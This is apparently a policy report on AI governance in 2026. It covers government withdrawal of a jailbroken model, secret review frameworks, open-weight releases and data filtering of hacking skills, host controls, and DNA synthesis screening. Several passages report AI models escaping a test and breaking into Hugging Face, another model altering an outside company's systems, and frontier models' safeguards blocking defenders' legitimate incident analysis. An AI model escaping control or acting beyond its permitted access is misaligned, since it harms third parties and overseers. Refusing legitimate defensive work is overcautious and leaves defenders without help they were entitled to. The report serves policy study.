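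Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path. A developer that refuses a short delay therefore risks a shutdown of unknown length after customers have built the model into their products. Few companies would take that chance, especially if they were about to go public, as both Anthropic and OpenAI were.

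The order's critics include Dean Ball, who had served in the Trump administration. He wrote in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created an involuntary licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his later views are those of someone with an interest in the outcome.

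"Licensing in practice" fairly describes June and July, but it is less clear how well it fits the autumn. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies agreed to audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called this approach "self-policing". But the government still has the powers it used against Anthropic, so developers have reason to ask before releasing a model.

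### Speed, predictability and scale

The June letter was much faster than any of the laws or verification schemes. Kessler explained that such letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that an export licence does. By Mark and Scher's figures, an important regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and up to 90 more days in a final review. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting drafting, and open-weight models have usually caught up by then.

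The government was slower to restore access, which took 18 days. The limits on GPT-5.6, though, may have ended too soon for defenders. The government gave its approval 12 days after the model's limited launch. wolfSSL needed about that long to release one fix, which left users no time to install the fix.

The design does badly on predictability. A developer can't work out in advance whether its model will cross a classified threshold, though the framework lets it ask. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies the White House didn't brief may not join because they know too little about the terms. The order also provides no appeal, and under section 5(c) it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

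Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell a security decision from a political one. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Ball, quoted by Steptoe, could not say whether the withdrawal was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but thinks this history leaves little reason to trust the administration.

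The system can work while only a few American companies hold the capability, because officials can negotiate with each of them directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and an official said the administration was also engaging with "many more" industry partners. If 15 models a year each need a 30-day review, the government has one or two under review at any time. At 100 models a year, it has about eight, and would need several times as many specialists or have to accept shallower reviews.

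The government has less leverage over foreign developers. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't need. The security expert Bruce Schneier assumed in June that other frontier developers were at most a few months behind Anthropic and open models less than a year behind. Schneier (2026) concludes in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* that a ban at best delays the problem. A delay can still be useful, as the arithmetic of adaptation buffers shows, but only if the restricted model can do something dangerous that the others can't.

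### A rule about who the user is

Anthropic's shutdown went much further than the letter required because the letter's rule depended on users' citizenship, which the company could not check. An internet address gives some idea of where a person is but does not show their citizenship, and the rule also covered foreigners in the United States. Many requests also don't come directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which may automatically pass on requests from foreign staff.

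Even a good check for foreign users would have left Anthropic at risk of violating the rule. Suppose a model has 200 million users, half of them foreign, and a check introduced overnight stops 99% of the foreign users. One million would still get through, and each could count as a violation. Switching the model off was the only safe way to comply, so a rule aimed at foreigners also cut off every American user, including people defending American networks.

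Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June exempted the organisations on an attached list, along with their foreign employees. This avoided the problem because Anthropic could easily tell which accounts belonged to a listed organisation. According to Bove, over 100 companies and federal agencies regained access this way. The same method would not work for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

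If a rule restricts access based on who the user is, developers need a way to verify users before it takes effect. Governments could ask them to build one in advance, perhaps by extending the identity checks that OpenAI and Anthropic already use for security professionals. An emergency order could then block unverified users from the most dangerous features and leave the rest of the service running. But identity checks reduce privacy and shut out people without the right documents, and people can evade them with a borrowed account.

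Nationality would be a poor test even if it could be verified perfectly. It would let in an American criminal and shut out a Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's software. A test based on what someone does with the model, or on whether an organisation has a good reason to use it, is harder to apply but much more closely related to the danger.

### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models on them, as they can with any public benchmark. Details of how the government stores unreleased models would also help spies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

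Discretion lets officials respond to dangers that rule-writers didn't foresee, and developers can't design a model to fall just below a threshold they don't know. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

These arguments justify hiding the test questions, but not the whole framework. The government has long published the thresholds at which export rules apply, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its methods secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes the same division for AI. For example, a public rule could cover any model that can build a complete exploit for an up-to-date browser without human help, while the flaws used in the test could stay classified.

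Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the rules and their smaller rivals haven't. A startup may therefore not learn that its model needs review until it is ready to launch. The White House gave no security reason for withholding the unclassified parts. An official told Axios only that "just because things are unclassified" doesn't mean the White House will broadcast them.

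Outsiders also need to know the rules to judge whether officials apply them, as Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in a statement quoted in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. If officials approve a dangerous model because its developer has friends in government, a secret standard makes the favour very hard to detect.

### What a statute could do

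On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. De Mooy's proposal would allow restrictions, provided officials identified a legal power and explained why they were using it.

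| | Practice in summer 2026 | OpenAI's plan | De Mooy's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A classified threshold | A rule aimed at the most capable models | Published categories of capability |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days, with no stated consequence | A deadline in law, after which the developer may release | A maximum period, after which release is the default |
| Power to block | Commerce claimed it under export law | None for CAISI | Only under an identified legal power |
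| Reasons and appeal | Neither required by the order | The developer publishes the findings and its response | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| Regular public reporting | None required by the order | Developers' reports on risks and safeguards | Yearly figures on reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction |

OpenAI's version suits OpenAI because the company would always make the final decision. It would work for a developer that cares about its reputation and responds to criticism, but it would not stop one that published a damning evaluation and released the model anyway. A statute therefore needs a power to block a release, at least for a while.

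The courts would probably accept such a power if Congress designed it carefully. Mark and Scher expect developers to argue that restricting a model restricts speech. They advise that, to survive this challenge, an approval system should have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government should have to justify each refusal. Critics of the secret framework want much the same safeguards for reasons of fairness.

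The government can follow fair procedure and still act quickly. Officials normally have to give a company a hearing before they take away its licence, but Mark and Scher point out that courts have let them act first in emergencies, such as when they seize diseased food. An emergency AI order could take effect at once and lapse after two weeks unless the government gave the developer its evidence and defended the order before a judge. Such an order would have been as quick as the June letter and would have made the dispute over the jailbreak public.

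Judges and officials would also need a way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting a standard for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. Standards written by developers will tend to favour them, so an independent body should set the final version.

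Technical standards would still go out of date quickly. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt an AI approval agency from White House review and from the usual public comment period. This would save months but remove one of the public's main chances to object. Congress could instead let new thresholds take effect immediately and require the agency to take comments and revise the thresholds afterwards.

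The hardest choice is what should happen when a review runs late. If the developer may then release the model, an overworked agency will let some dangerous models through unexamined. If the developer must keep waiting, officials can block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. Release by default seems better as long as the emergency power exists, because officials would then have to give a reason for any further delay. But it makes the agency's capacity crucial, because if 30 models a year need review and the agency can manage only 20, ten will be released without one.

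CAISI is not ready to take on this work. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and says officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. OpenAI's plan would delay mandatory reviews until the centre had enough money and expertise. Until then, the government would still have to rely on voluntary cooperation and whatever emergency powers the courts allow.

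## Models anyone can download: Kimi K3.1 Pro and rules for open weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers the company controlled, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. A developer worried about misuse therefore has to act before publishing them. Moonshot did so in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, deliberately making the open-weight model worse at hacking.

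### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a lot of extra training. During that training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding material.

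Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained without these cuts. Each model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. It received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. An attacker is in a similar position just after a fix comes out. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

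| Open-weight model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% |

The extra training added about 57 points, and the cuts removed less than 10 of them. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to match the uncut version's results in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and some may now be beyond the model however often it tries, but an attacker willing to keep retrying loses little overall.

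Attackers who wanted the best free model for building exploits could instead download DeepSeek's, which did better on this test than the released K3.1 Pro. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, because one developer's restraint achieves little if a rival publishes a stronger model.

Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a frontier target, so as closed models improve, Moonshot can publish increasingly capable hacking tools, provided they stay a few months behind. A fixed-capability target would instead rule out any open release that could, for example, take over a fully updated server without human help, however good closed models became. A three-month lag still helps defenders somewhat, but it is only about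 as long as maintainers get by industry convention to fix a single flaw.

Maier thinks other developers should publish the same comparison, which seems right. Outsiders can test the released weights, but they can't check how much the filtering achieved unless Moonshot also shows them the version it kept back. A reviewer with legal access to both versions could measure the difference.

### What filtering can and cannot do

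Researchers have had better results than Moonshot, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones but did about as well on unrelated tests. Filtering also made it hard to teach them the missing material later, even with 300 million tokens of it, and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

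*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering on medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing individual tokens from the training data harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents, and filtering worked better as models got larger. The largest filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered one to reach the same performance on medical text.

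Moonshot probably got less from filtering partly because it started after K3 had already learned from its main training data, so the filtering affected only later training. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills. Many of the particular facts needed to make a pathogen appear in a small set of documents that a developer can remove, but building an exploit requires understanding how programs handle memory, which a good coding assistant also needs. One comparison can't show which of these reasons mattered more.

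Filtering keeps a model from learning something, but a user can still supply the information later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A well-funded group could also train the missing skill back in. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed how much a model's hacking can improve through further training alone. Filtering is still harder to undo than safeguards added after training. People can remove those safeguards from downloaded weights, in some cases within minutes, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

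On this evidence, filtering works well for keeping specialised biological knowledge out of an open model but poorly for keeping out hacking skills. Even in biology it has a drawback, because vaccine researchers also get a less knowledgeable model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for technical safeguards of this kind alongside better preparation by society and new standards, which is sensible because a single developer's filter leaves so much undone.

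### What a developer gives up

The effects of releasing a model's weights depend on who runs the model afterwards. Most people who use open-weight models do so through a hosting company, which has some of the powers the developer gave up.

| Action | Closed model | Open weights on a host's service | Open weights on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or ban a user | Developer | Each host | Nobody |
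| See what people ask for | Developer | Each host, if it keeps records | Nobody |
| Block a newly found jailbreak | Developer, for everyone at once | Each host, for its own customers | Only the user |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Each host separately | Nobody |

Anthropic used all four of these powers in 2026, when it banned hackers' accounts, studied their records, and withdrew Fable 5 until a new classifier was ready. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, people with the original files could have kept using the Amazon jailbreak indefinitely. The Decoder quotes AISI as warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

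A developer can attach legal conditions to its weights. Moonshot did this with K3, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the licence as restrictive. Such terms may influence a company that has lawyers and customers, but they do nothing to stop criminals, and the developer may never find out that anyone has broken them.

For many users, though, the loss of control is the main attraction of open weights. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned Donald Trump about the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The Fable 5 letter had just cut off every foreign customer. A French hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't depend on Washington for continued access.

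### The law on published weights

American export law has so far not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its "diffusion rule", which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule exempted open-weight models. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing the rule.

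*The Open Weight Paradox* objects that the exemption leaves most open-source development outside the controls. Under the rule, a company needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for anyone to download. This is because export licensing works by checking who receives something, and a public download has no list of recipients. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* likewise attributes the exemption to the difficulty of containing a model after publication. That is a good reason not to license each download, but it doesn't settle whether officials should examine a model before its developer publishes it.

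Other legal tools are no better suited to open weights. Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that freely published software generally falls outside the export regulations. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what Americans could sell to the company but wouldn't stop them from downloading its models. The statute that gives the president broad emergency powers over foreign commerce exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects restrictions on services and transactions to have the best chance in court.

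The government's 2026 testing framework also exempts open-weight models, but reports differ on whose. MacCarthy tentatively reads the exemption as covering both Chinese models and American ones, such as Meta's. Nobody outside the government can check this because the White House has not published the framework. If he is right, a developer planning an open release has less testing to do than one that keeps its model on a monitored server, even though only the developer with the server can correct a mistake after release.

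During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained access to the internet because of an outside tester's misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test that version less because more people will be able to run it.

China has more direct power over the leading open-weight developers, because most of them are Chinese. In July its commerce ministry was reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending model weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In October the government proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports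 that these measures were still open for public comment. A general model such as K3.1 Pro can also find flaws, so whether the restrictions covered it would depend largely on how officials classified it. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

### Hosts and cloud providers

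In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of published weights. Hardware may be one such chokepoint for the largest models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Few people own such a server, so most users would need a company to run the model for them, and that company can ask who they are.

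The service the company sells determines what it learns about its customers. A *model host* runs K3.1 Pro and sells the answers, so it can read requests, notice an attack in progress and close the account. A *cloud provider* that rents out bare servers knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but usually not what they run on them. An attacker will prefer a cloud provider, even if running the model themselves takes more work.

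Most proposals for identity checks at cloud providers were designed for training, which involves a few large customers and long jobs. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A rule that applied to anyone renting 1,000 chips would probably catch a developer training a frontier model but miss someone running K3.1 Pro on 64. Lowering the threshold to 64 would cover many ordinary startups and university laboratories. A better rule might require a basic identity check for everyone who rents data-centre chips, much as banks check everyone who opens an account, and reserve closer scrutiny for unusual customers.

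*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is the most systematic survey of such measures. It covers 20 mechanisms for governing *inference*, the stage at which people use a finished model, and groups them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Major commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15 of the 20. Ansari rated the mechanisms himself. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

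Having the technology is only a minimum requirement, and Ansari also considers who might try to defeat it. His threat model combines three levels of attacker skill with four roles: the AI model's developer, the company that runs it, the person who uses it, and someone who modifies it. The mechanisms work reasonably well when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of them is adequate if a capable state runs the model. Someone who retrains a model can remove any control built into it, but controls on the platform around it may survive.

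A host can choose to screen its customers whatever has happened to the model, but price competition gives it little reason to. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and that competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A host with almost no profit margin can't easily pay for a team to investigate suspicious accounts, and if it does screen, it loses customers to hosts that don't. A legal duty on every host to screen would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

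If the Commerce Department can treat the use of a hosted model as an export, as it did with Fable 5, it could presumably apply the same reasoning to an American host of K3.1 Pro. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that this reasoning would extend the department's power to many activities that export controls have not covered before. Congress could instead give hosts a narrower duty to identify customers and report attacks, without treating each answer as an export.

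Stout favours control at this point too, because companies that provide access to models can often prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. They see account creation, payments and patterns of use long before a regulator does. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, similarly points to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools as the places where AI connects to the outside world. But Stout's own example shows the limits of relying on providers. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not have stood out among ordinary customers. A small host with less money for security would probably notice even less.

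Privacy limits how closely hosts should monitor requests. Reading every request is far more intrusive than recording who trained a large model, and many companies choose open weights so that nobody else sees their data. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology for it.

### Smaller models and private hardware

These control points weaken as models shrink. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* describes a compressed version of K3 that stores each parameter in about 2.5 bits, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 875 gigabytes. Its makers checked that it runs on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fit in one server and have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. Mozilla recommended at least 64 chips for the original. Compression makes a model less accurate, and a version that writes adequate prose might still fail at the precise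 work of building an exploit. But a criminal group with a few hundred thousand dollars could probably buy such a server and never deal with a host.

A home computer is much further from being able to run K3. A top consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, which at four bits per parameter holds a model of at most 64 billion parameters, about one forty-fourth the size of K3. An attacker at home has to wait until a model that small can do what K3.1 Pro does now. Epoch AI's finding suggests this takes up to a year after the ability first appears at the frontier.

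If an open-weight model has a dangerous ability five months after the first closed model, and a model that runs at home has it after 12, host controls cover most users for the seven months in between. This usefully extends the adaptation buffer, but the extension ends once the home model is available, and actors who can afford a server can avoid host controls from the start.

Host controls mainly affect people with little money and no hardware. These include the inexperienced hackers and angry former employees whom security firms expect to become more numerous as AI improves, so the controls apply where the number of capable actors is growing fastest. The controls do little about state programmes or rich gangs, most of which were already dangerous.

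### Openness, review or a ban

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies signed a letter warning Washington against broad restrictions on open models. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* counts nearly 150 companies behind the letter, while Lawfare counts more than 230 companies and organisations besides those three. The signatories included OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models.

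Their best evidence came from an incident that month. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. When the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with frontier closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test, so a policy keeping GLM-5.2 off American servers would have hindered the defenders without stopping the attack.

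Openness also helps defence on a larger scale. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and that cheap local models may be the only affordable way to check logs and catch phishing on all of them. This seems plausible for routine work, which small models do well. It is a weaker argument for publishing the most capable model, since few of those devices could run it.

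Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive rejects a ban on open models and prefers chip controls, mandatory safety testing and action against distillation. The Hindustan Times editorial criticises these measures for favouring companies that already own a lot of computing power. It also notes that Nvidia gains from having many small builders, because they all need chips. Since both positions suit the companies that hold them, the arguments need checking on their own merits.

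MacCarthy thinks banning open models as a class is a terrible idea, but he wants open and closed models to face the same mandatory risk review, and any model that fails to be banned. Critics answer that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only honest users. MacCarthy replies that people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face and run them on clouds owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which obey American law. A ban would remove a dangerous model from these services, and most people would not bother to look for it elsewhere.

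He is right that inconvenience deters many people, but his comparison with gun control is weak because one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone, whereas somebody has to make and smuggle each illegal gun. K3 is 1.56 terabytes and would take about 35 hours to download over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. The ban would therefore have to rely mainly on restricting the hosts, and would weaken as compressed and smaller models made hosts unnecessary.

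Others fear that restrictions would move people to places where nobody is watching. A Just Security essay on American technological power argues that closing American open-weight development would not slow China and would steer the world towards Chinese models. Ansari cites research concluding that restricting access to open models without also governing the hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. MacCarthy also expects displacement but considers it a benefit, because fewer people would use the model once it went underground.

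The benefit of banning an open model probably depends on what else people can download. If officials had banned K3.1 Pro in November, the ban would have protected nobody, because hackers could have used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test. A ban on the first open model that can help a novice make a pathogen would matter much more, because there would be no substitute. Reviewers should therefore ask what a release adds to what is already available. A Just Security article on software export bans also favours judging open models one at a time. It argues that blanket export controls would force developers to check every user, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

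Judging models one at a time is feasible for major releases but not for everything built on them. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face hosts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If each took one working day to test, 100 testers would need about six years. Reviewers would therefore have to examine the original model and estimate what others could turn it into. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It trained private versions to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that they fell short of o3, a closed model it had already released.

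The Manhattan Institute would rather encourage safer open models than ban dangerous ones. Leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute would grant it only to laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Users would then have an alternative to Chinese models, which the American testing body CAISI found much easier to misuse. It reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models.

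That gap matters for people who use a model as released or through a host, but it matters little for anyone who removes the safeguards. The schedule might help defenders more, since a software company that knows when weights will appear can plan its repairs around the date. But the American models would have to be good enough to win customers from the best Chinese ones, and if they were also better at hacking, they would shorten the lag for everyone, including attackers. The institute concedes that the range between too weak to compete and too dangerous to release may be narrow. Data filtering could widen it in biology, where a model can be better at most things without knowing more about pathogens.

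### Whether weights are speech

Any American rule that stops a developer from publishing weights may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Courts have protected some computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

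Whether weights count as speech is a harder question. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and learn what the developer thinks, so weights look more like a machine than an essay. But researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and a ban on publication would stop that research. Even if courts decided that weights are speech, the government could still argue that it is regulating what the model can do rather than any message.

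Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whatever the courts eventually decide. In practice, these would be much the same safeguards that Mark and Scher recommend for approving closed models. The protections have few drawbacks if reviewers have access to the model before its weights are public, and Moonshot's recent releases show how that could work. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before the weights were due, and had done much the same with K3. During such a period, the developer can still withdraw the model, and officials can test it without delaying paying customers' access.

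Defenders would want more than 12 days between a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights. A 90-day gap would give testers time to examine the model and let the owners of critical systems use it to search their own software for flaws. For most open releases the delay would do little harm, because customers could already use the hosted model, but hospitals and others that can't send their data to an outside service would have to wait. American law could require Meta or OpenAI to observe the gap, but Moonshot would have to agree to it or the Chinese government would have to impose it.

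## Control of physical inputs: DNA synthesis screening

Someone who runs downloaded weights on private hardware escapes every control on models, but no model can produce a pathogen by itself. Producing one takes biological materials, equipment and weeks of laboratory work. One of those materials is custom-made DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialised companies called providers. A provider can check an order before filling it, and the check is the same whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

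DNA synthesis means using chemicals or enzymes to build DNA sequences from scratch, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* explains. A researcher designs the sequence on a computer, and a provider makes the molecule. Nearly all customers want the DNA for ordinary work on medicines, crops or basic biology, so good screening has to stop a very small number of orders without slowing the rest.

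### How a provider checks an order

DNA synthesis providers screen both the sequence and the customer, a process Gammack describes from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The provider checks the order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other dangers, usually by comparing it with databases of known ones. If it finds a "sequence of concern", it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Vaccine researchers also need such sequences, so a match is not evidence of bad intent, and the decision depends heavily on the customer check.

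Official US guidance recommends verifying everyone who receives a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer, according to the *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page of ASPR, the part of the US health department that prepares for emergencies. Investigators can use these records to trace the material if something goes wrong.

Reporting matters because a customer whose order is refused can try another provider. Suppose 80% of providers screen orders, and each of these flags 90% of the dangerous ones. A provider picked at random would then flag a dangerous order 72% of the time. If the same person tried three providers, at least one would flag the order about 98% of the time, assuming their mistakes were independent. Trying more providers therefore makes an attacker easier to find, but only if the flags reach an agency that acts on them quickly.

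Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a provider that skips it can win business from one that doesn't. Gammack calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system" and wants Congress to replace it with enforceable rules. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in June 2026 in signing an open letter that asked for mandatory screening. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other companies operate, but the DNA manufacturers were asking for rules that would bind themselves.

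### The rules at the end of 2026

Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from providers that followed good practice, but a 2025 presidential order set that requirement aside and called for a replacement.

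The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen orders with a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The screening services must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report any concerns they can't resolve.

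The policy also has penalties, which the 2024 framework lacked. A researcher who violates it can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The violation can also count against their whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone but is not required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) also reports doubts about NIST's capacity, because the government has given the agency a lot of work to do in a short time without enough money.

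Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the private market. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. The House bill was introduced only on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early in its term, with binding rules from Commerce within a year. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, the rules might not exist until the spring of 2028.

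The European Union has proposed screening rules but has not yet made them law. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), the proposal's official text, argues that differing or missing national rules raise costs, put careful companies at a disadvantage and weaken prevention. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* says the proposal would introduce common screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for laboratory machines that make DNA. An advisory group would monitor new dangers, including those from AI models used in biology. Members of Austria's upper house were still debating the proposal on 7 October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). All the parties supported its general aims, but Austria's states warned against moving ever more powers to the Commission.

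The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who supplies or uses synthetic nucleic acids in the country, but providers can ignore it because it is not binding. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate and report concerns to the authorities, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

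American screening rules could spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points out that a foreign provider may adopt screening to sell in the United States. This seems plausible for large exporters, though a provider that sells only in its own region would have no such reason.

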